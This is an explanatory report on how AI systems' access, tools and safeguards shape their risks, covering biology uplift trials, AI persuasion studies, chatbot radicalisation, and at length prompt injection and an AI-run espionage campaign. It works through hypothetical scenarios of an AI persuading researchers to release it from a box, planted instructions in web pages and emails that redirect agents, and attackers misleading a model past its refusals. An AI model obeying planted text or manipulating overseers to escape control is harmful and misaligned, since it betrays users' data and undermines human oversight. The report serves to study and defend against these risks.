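Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools five months later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The gain over those five months was larger than the gain Mythos 5 got from having tools, although the tools may have improved as well as the model.

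The software around a model can also change what it can do, even without web access. In a hypothetical example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model that cannot attack computers by itself may gain that ability if a developer puts the manual for attack software into its standing instructions. Other software links several models. In Tree of Thought, for example, one model proposes several possible next steps towards an answer, and a second judges which are worth pursuing.

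Every test score measures a model together with some set of tools and software, so a model's absolute capability may be higher than any score so far indicates. As Sharkey and colleagues put it, tests of behaviour can show that a system can do something but cannot conclusively show that it can't.

The tools a model has can also affect tests of dangerous abilities. Expert teams who used Mythos 5.2 in a biological risk exercise reported "significant operational issues". In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic attributed these issues to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's capability. The same model might have produced better results with better software.

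Safeguards also change scores. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In the Hacker News list of scores, the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differed by only half a percentage point on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work through a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%.

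When Fable 5 refused a question, an older model, Opus 4.8, could answer instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of several comparisons when testers allowed this, but significantly lower when they counted refusals as failures. The combined result matters to customers, but measuring what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards requires a different test.

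These comparisons show how tools, software and safeguards affect success at a task, which is only one factor in the formula, so none of them measures harm.

### Can either access or capability settle the danger?

A model file that nobody runs is harmless, however capable the model is, because without access its chance of success is zero, which makes the whole product zero. But any model that people use has at least one affordance, the people who read its output. Sharkey and colleagues also count the number of people a system reaches as part of its affordances, so a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has considerable access to the world even without tools.

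One hypothetical example is a dangerous system whose only connection to the outside is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. A capable enough system might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access. Its contextual capabilities (what it can do with its current access) would be small, but its reachable capabilities (what it could do after gaining more access) could be very large. The example includes no estimate of how likely the researchers would be to agree, but it shows why a list of a system's tools can understate what it could eventually do.

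Today's models do not fit well with the opposite claim, that capability alone determines how dangerous a system is because a sufficiently capable one would get whatever access it lacked. Mythos 5.2, for example, went outside its test sandbox less often than weaker models did. Even a very persuasive system can get a password only from someone who has it.

Stix and colleagues expect limits on AI systems' affordances and permissions to reduce risk now and in the near future, but they doubt this will last. More advanced systems may persuade people to lift the limits, or get around them in ways nobody has foreseen. Some research systems already reached computers outside their intended limits in 2026.

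The disagreement is largely about how capable a system must be before limits on access stop working. Researchers have not established that level, and it probably differs from one limit to another. A system might be able to persuade a tired employee to approve a request long before it could escape a network with no outside connection.

### Access that lowers risk

Some kinds of access make harm less likely. A system that can look up a drug's current dosage has less need to guess, and one that can use a calculator will make fewer arithmetic mistakes. In the formula, this lowers the chance of a harmful attempt. The higher score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam is consistent with this, but exam scores are a poor guide to how many people will be harmed by wrong answers.

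Tool calls are also easier to record than what people do with advice. When an agent changes a file, the software that makes the change can log it, whereas a person who follows a chatbot's written instructions may leave no such record. Logs can reduce the damage if someone reads them soon enough.

An agent may also need write access to repair a mistake, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup. But permission to restore backups often comes with permission to overwrite or delete them. A company can keep most of the benefit by letting the agent restore files while leaving deletion to a person.

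### Access that grows over time

A system's access may grow after it starts work. A user who is happy with an assistant that reads email may later let it send replies, and then connect a calendar and a payment card. Each step can seem small, especially if the previous one went well. An agent with a terminal may be able to expand its own access, without another decision from the user, by installing a browser or writing a tool.

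Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances, including the number of people it reaches. They want developers to release systems in stages and move to the next stage only if it appears safe. Stix and colleagues recommend rechecking deployment context, affordances and permissions at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

A safety test of a system may be a poor guide to its risks once it is given more access. In the bills example, a company that tested its read-only system and then let it make payments on its own would multiply the expected harm by 60 without changing the model.

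## Harm a chatbot can do without acting online itself

A chat-only system can do harm only if someone believes, copies or carries out what it writes. In the example of the suppliers' bills, an employee did this by paying the wrong account. The text can also be a laboratory procedure, a political argument or a reply to someone in despair.

The person's role in the harm varies. Someone planning a crime wants the chatbot's help and supplies the intent, money and equipment. A voter chatting with a campaign's bot may not realise that it is meant to change their mind, and a lonely user may be the one harmed. The evidence is strongest for persuasion, where researchers have run large experiments, and weakest for harm to users.

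### Technical help: a trial in a real laboratory

Language models do very well on written biology tests, and governments and AI companies worry that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

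The novices had five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

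Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. This difference could easily be due to chance. A larger share of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

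Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Access could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but it probably didn't increase it fivefold.

The models may still have helped, despite the main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to carry one project through from beginning to end.

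The same generation of models helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the multiple-choice and written work.

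The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some people evidently ignored good answers or made them worse. In the laboratory, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it.

### Newer evidence about the trial

Both studies mostly used models from mid-2025, which are now old, and nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest thing is a reanalysis of the first trial, released in November 2026 by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe how the team read participants' conversations with the models and compared them with their laboratory notebooks.

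The team looked closely at one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The manual work may have been less of an obstacle than the original records suggested. According to those records, 56 people with models requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them made the correct product. However, many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual work was as high as 41%, about twice what the original records implied.

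Much of the failure happened before any lab work began, partly because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more benefit. That seems likely, but the 41% may overestimate how well everyone else would do, since the people who chose correctly were perhaps more careful.

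In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak dispute the idea that the need for hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, will keep novices from doing harm. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it takes tacit knowledge. Still, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they worked in a fully equipped laboratory that someone else had paid for.

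### Is the same information on the open web?

In both biology studies, the comparison group had internet access. The studies therefore directly tested the common objection that a chatbot adds no danger because it only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine.

The objection holds up fairly well for the laboratory work, at least for the models of 2025. People using published papers and videos got about as far through the core tasks as people who also had a chatbot.

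It does much worse on the computer tasks. The control group could search the same web but was far less accurate, so a lack of access to the facts cannot have held it back. A novice may not know the right search term, or which of two conflicting papers applies to their case. A model can take a confused description of a problem and suggest what went wrong, which a web page can't do.

The objection also assumes that a model would withhold what a search engine reveals, or at least that refusing would be pointless. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Developers have changed their safeguards since, so the figure may be lower for current products.

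As models improve, the help they add beyond the open web will also change, while the web itself stays roughly as useful as before. A comparison from 2025 therefore can't establish how much a model released in late 2026 adds.

### Persuasion

A chatbot needs only words to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain and almost 19,000 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

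In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a policy on a 0 to 100 scale, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Some participants instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, to show how much ratings changed without persuasion.

The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid research time beforehand. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the neutral chat, and how much further the AI models moved them.

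| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate analysis, in which AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly with coaching, but this could be due to chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

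Speed and volume explain most of the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Conversation partners that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. How strongly they felt a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was inaccurate. A dishonest campaign could therefore benefit about as much from a model that invents facts as from one that tells the truth, unless the model's developer prevents it.

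In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Donating is real behaviour, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller step than changing a vote or handing over savings.

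Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. Many people talk to a chatbot every day, and the effect of repeated conversations is still unknown.

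The participants were paid to have the conversation. Outside a study, a persuader has to find an audience. A chatbot without tools can only influence people who open it, but one that can send messages from thousands of accounts can choose whom to approach, unless the platforms block it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how convincing each message is.

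### Long private conversations

A chatbot may also harm its user without anyone intending it. If a user describes a grievance or a frightening belief, the model may treat it as reasonable because it tends to agree with people, and no friend is there to object. The model's early agreeable replies also stay in its input and can shape later ones.

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested ten chatbots for this pattern. They used scripted conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants that moved from first curiosity to talk of action, and rated each of about 1,800 replies for risk.

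Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab.ai, gave high-risk replies 162 times out of 180, compared with about one in 30 for mainstream chatbots. Companion apps, designed to act like a friend or partner, did worse than general assistants because they more often gave uncritical or emotional support. Only Claude consistently calmed the conversation down.

The average risk score for mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, on a scale from one to five. Models usually kept the style they started with, even as the prompts became more extreme. High-risk replies more often confirmed a conspiracy theory than called for violence.

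Dukić and colleagues tested chatbots with scripted prompts and no real users, so their study cannot show whether the chatbots' replies lead anyone to extremism. The replies depended far more on the chatbot than on the prompts, which suggests that developers can prevent much of the problem without changing what their systems can access.

The available figures on suicide and delusion mostly measure how many chatbot users show signs of suicidal thinking or delusion. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of them (over a million people) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% (more than half a million) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of these people would have been ill or in crisis anyway, and some may have found the chatbot helpful. The estimates do not show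 how many got worse because of it.

Some families have gone to court. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, not research findings. Even a complete record of the conversations would not establish what he would have done without them, but it could show whether the system failed to respond properly to someone plainly in danger. A company can act on such a failure without proof of what caused the death.

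Records of AI incidents do not show how common harm through conversation is. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to American investors. They attributed 1,107 incidents to what the system could or could not do, 472 to its interaction with people, and 315 to wider effects on society.

The 472 and the 1,107 don't separate harm that came through people from harm that systems did by themselves. For example, when a student wanted help with homework, Google's Gemini told the student to die, and Allmendinger and colleagues counted this under the system's capabilities because the chatbot had malfunctioned. The incidents also include car crashes and a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. OpenAI is missing because it did not file such disclosures, although it was linked to more incidents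 than any company in the sample except Google's owner, Alphabet.

### An AI that can only talk

The hypothetical system that manipulates researchers through a terminal is part of an argument much older than today's chatbots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought a very intelligent AI confined to a terminal could talk people into letting it out. A common reply was that the person at the screen could simply say no.

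In 2002 Yudkowsky began to test that reply with role-plays called the AI-box experiments. He played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They exchanged text messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win just by refusing to let him out until the time was up. Yudkowsky was not allowed to offer real money or favours. The first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two.

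This is very weak evidence about AI. There were only five games, all with volunteers, and the players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers who lost. A gatekeeper in a game also risks little by giving in. At most, the games show that some people who expect to hold out against a clever human give in. They don't show how often a trained guard would fail, and the two games in which the gatekeeper held out show that refusing can work.

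In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They discussed precautions such as restricting its output and resetting it between questions so that it cannot build up a plan over a long conversation. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI without such limits but could still be dangerous. One difficulty is that people want an oracle so that they can act on its answers. If someone builds a machine that the oracle designed and nobody fully understands, the oracle has affected the world while still limited to answering questions.

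The persuasion experiments of 2026 are much better evidence than the role-plays, though they tested an easier task. An AI can now change opinions more than expert debaters can, using only text. Participants moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, but they had no duty to resist, and the questions were political ones where agreeing had no consequences for them. A gatekeeper knows the AI's goal and has instructions to refuse. Knowing that it is an AI may not help much, since in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

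The experiments support one of the precautions for oracles. Limiting the AI to short, slow messages removed its advantage over the debaters. But it was still as persuasive as a well-prepared human expert, so the limit would work best together with a rule that the person who talks to the AI has no power to release it.

The effect fades over several months, but that is less reassuring here than for elections, because a gatekeeper has to give in only once.

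## Hostile content that reaches connected systems

An AI system that searches the web or reads someone's email takes in text from strangers, some of whom write it to take control of the system. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company or access to the user's computer, so this is a different problem from users deliberately misusing their own agents.

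Reading alone creates this risk because a model receives a web page together with the user's question, just as it received the tool's result in the weather example. The software usually marks where each part came from, but Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that these markers are not enough, because the model still receives everything as a single stream of text. A developer can train the model to give the user's words priority, but no fixed rule makes it do so.

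Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model has no separate input for data. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from outside content rather than from the user.

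A model can't ignore every instruction in the content it reads, because a user may ask it to follow the set-up steps in a manual or do what a colleague requested by email. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that causes it to misjudge.

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to compare hotel prices, and one of the hotel pages contains a planted instruction. The agent fetches the page, and the model's next tool call is a request to open the user's mail. The software carries out the request because it looks like any other, and the mail service allows it because the user is already logged in.

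Ordinary browsers have kept websites from reading each other's data since 1995. An agent can weaken that protection because it can read every site its user can. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In four of them, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

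### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak its user's private data to an attacker.

Suppose an AI assistant summarises a person's email and can send and delete messages. The mailbox holds private data, including password-reset messages. It also holds untrusted content, because anyone can send it an email. A stranger's email instructs the assistant to forward the reset messages to an outside address and delete the originals. If the assistant follows the instruction, the stranger can take over the user's other accounts.

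| What the assistant can do | What the planted email can achieve | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read all mail and send replies | The stranger gets the reset messages | Nothing |
| Read and reply only in a separate mailbox for newsletters | It may make the assistant send unwanted mail, but there are no reset messages to steal | Help with personal mail |
| Read only notes the user wrote, and send mail | Nothing, because the model never receives it | Help with incoming mail |
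| Read all mail, but send nothing out | It may distort the summary, but the reset messages stay private | Automatic replies, and help with anything on the web |

The last arrangement is harder to achieve than it looks. Willison points out that any tool that can request a web address can pass stolen information to whoever runs that address, even if the request only loads an image. A browser limited to reading pages can therefore still send data out.

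He lists 17 products and features in which researchers had found this kind of flaw by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But they can't do this for users who combine tools from different makers.

Removing a system's means of sending data out also does nothing against attacks that don't steal data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test in which a planted instruction made a mail assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looked ordinary, so the user had no reason to check for a missing message.

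### How often attacks succeed

That test was part of a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and computer control. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

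The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for single-message attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Gray Swan has since turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark, which several developers now use. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

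| Model | Reported by | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | Not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | Not given | 8.5% |

Anthropic used 1,130 attacks, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a larger set of 1,810. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra don't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack. Anthropic also tested its own models without added safeguards, but the OpenAI models it tested may have had some.

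In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

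An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Anthropic tested its models separately on coding, controlling a computer through its screen, and using a browser. The attackers had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-control scenario, and 10 at each browser scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the results are for models with extended reasoning switched on.

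| Setting and model | Added safeguards off | Added safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer control, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Computer control, Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

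The safeguards made the largest difference in the browser, partly because Anthropic used two filters there, one on what the model reads and one on what it tries to do. In the other two settings, it used only the first filter.

More capable models are not always harder to attack. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. In the competition, a model's capability was also only weakly linked to its resistance to attack.

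*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that mostly tested models without added defences, found an average attack success rate of 19.6%. The attacks also disrupted the work the user had asked for. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, completed 77.5% of its tasks without an injection and 62.6% with one.

### How a low rate grows

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For GPT-5.6 Sol, where a single attempt has a 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 38%.

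The measured figure was 20.0% because the attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and in a hard one, the fifteenth attempt may be almost as unlikely to succeed as the first.

Attackers can improve their chances by trying repeatedly. VentureBeat reported, in an article on the model's system card, that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

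Anthropic warns that a single instruction planted on a public page can affect any agent that reads it, so an attacker can also target many people at once. If 100,000 agents read the page and the instruction worked on 0.2% of them, the attacker would control 200 agents. The true number could be much lower, because the benchmark contains attacks that people had refined against known scenarios, while an attacker on the open web usually doesn't know what the agents are doing or which tools they have. Repeated attempts also make discovery more likely.

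### Real cases and their damage

Documented attacks on real users are far rarer than successful tests, and the known damage is small. In 2026 the security company Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer with planted instructions for the user's coding agent, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The instructions were to install malicious software and send out the codes that keep a person logged in to websites. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

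Rescorla describes another case, in which a researcher in 2025 found 18 papers on a public archive with hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to give a positive review. It is unclear whether the instructions made any reviews more positive. An attack like this only requires a person who relies on the model's opinion. The model doesn't need access to private data or a way to send data out.

The small number of cases is somewhat reassuring, but it probably understates how often attacks work. A user who gets a normal-looking answer may never check the long record of tool calls behind it. A password could also have been stolen in many other ways, so a victim might not suspect the agent.

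### What the defences cost

Developers train models to recognise planted instructions, often by having another AI invent attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker failed 99.79% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, up from 96.23% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Google runs more than 1,000 attack scenarios a day in a simulated copy of the web, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Mirror Web*.

Training has protected models better against attacks by users than against attacks from web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which the user tried to override its rules, but on 3.77% of those hidden in other content. More training could also make a model reject instructions it should follow, such as those in a manual the user has asked it to use.

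Filters vary widely in quality. For Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% with no filters, 7.6% with its older filters and 1.4% with improved ones. Each check takes time and computing power, and a false alarm stops legitimate work. Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers "very much a failing grade" in web security.

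Narrow permissions enforced by software still work when the model has been fooled, but they have the most obvious drawback, since an assistant that can't send email can't reply to it either. The Freedom of the Press Foundation advises journalists to keep agents off any device or network that handles highly sensitive information. That is sensible advice for a reporter with confidential sources, but it means doing much of their work without an agent.

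Human approval takes the user's time, and how much it helps depends on whether people read what they approve. Some coding tools ask whether the user trusts a project before an agent works on it. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who said that refusing makes the tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

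Approval can still help when the system asks only about actions that matter. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Telling the models to ask the user before certain steps cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its data leaks stayed at about the same level. These tests mostly measured accidents, and the benefit may be smaller against a deliberate attack because an attacker can try to make a harmful step look routine.

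A more thorough defence uses two models. One receives only the user's request and chooses which steps to take. The other, which has no tools, reads the untrusted pages and returns only specific items, such as a date or a price. An instruction in a page can't add a new step, because the model that chooses the steps never receives it.

An agent built this way is less flexible because it can't change its plan in response to something it reads, even when the user would want it to. Rescorla also considers such designs only a partial solution. They can stop an agent from sending mail to a stranger, but they don't prevent the reading model from returning a false price or an undeserved good review.

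### Can the problem be solved?

In July 2026, Anthropic's results for Opus 5 led some people to think that prompt injection might be nearly solved, at least in browsers. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude Code, called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

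No attack succeeded in the 129 test scenarios, but that result applies only with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. The scenarios were not a random sample of real attacks, and future attackers will look for methods that the test left out. Even a random sample of that size with no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a similar case involving Claude Code's automatic safety checks. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against the checks and recorded no successful attacks. An outside researcher then designed an attack that worked about 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, but in August it had made the automatic checks the default, in place of asking the user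 to approve each action.

Rescorla thinks a complete solution may be impossible with the way language models now work, because they receive instructions and data together. Better training and filters do not change that, but they have made attacks succeed much less often. In the browser tests, the success rate without added safeguards fell by almost nine-tenths between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The evidence so far supports Rescorla's view that the risk can be reduced but not eliminated. The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. If the agent that handles suppliers' bills can pay only accounts that an employee has already checked, an instruction planted in an invoice might make it pay the wrong amount or pay twice, but the agent can't send the money to the attacker's account.

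## People who use connected agents to attack others

Some attackers run their own agents instead of taking over someone else's. They buy or steal access to a model, or download an open-weight one, and attach tools that can reach other people's computers.

A chatbot without tools can already help a criminal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. But a person who breaks into a network on a chatbot's advice has to enter each command and report the result to the chatbot to get the next step, whereas an agent does all of this itself.

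Connected agents make attacks faster because nobody has to copy text between windows, and they let one person attack dozens of organisations at once. The attacker also needs less skill, because an agent receives error messages directly and can try something else. Someone following a chatbot's advice has to notice when it doesn't fit the network they are attacking.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

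In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it found and notified the authorities and affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a group the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

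The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers had connected Claude to security-testing software, most of it freely available, through MCP, a standard that many office connectors also use. Several copies of Claude worked on different targets at the same time. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers misled the model about what the work was for.

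People chose the targets and built the software around Claude. Anthropic says they then made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, including when to move from examining a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on getting into a network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

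Claude also made mistakes, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about how much the agent did

Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted the company's account. Security firms usually publish traces of an attack they describe, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, so that other organisations can look for them in their own records. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002 and named no victims, so outsiders could not check what had happened.

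The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it measured work. In the example above, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work as measured by time. Their share could be much larger if work is weighted by importance, since they picked the targets and decided when to attack. The figure is compatible with a few skilled people directing a very productive tool.

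Anthropic pointed to the speed of the requests as proof that Claude was working autonomously. The day after publication, it corrected its figure from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total at the peak, often several per second. That is still faster than anyone can type. But attack software without AI has long been able to work at such speeds, so speed alone does not show how much the model decided.

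Anthropic's next major report on misuse, in September 2026, did include technical traces for several groups, but not for GTG-1002. By then other organisations had also begun to describe attacks by AI agents. Their evidence makes Anthropic's general account more believable, but it can't confirm the percentage.

### Cases from 2026

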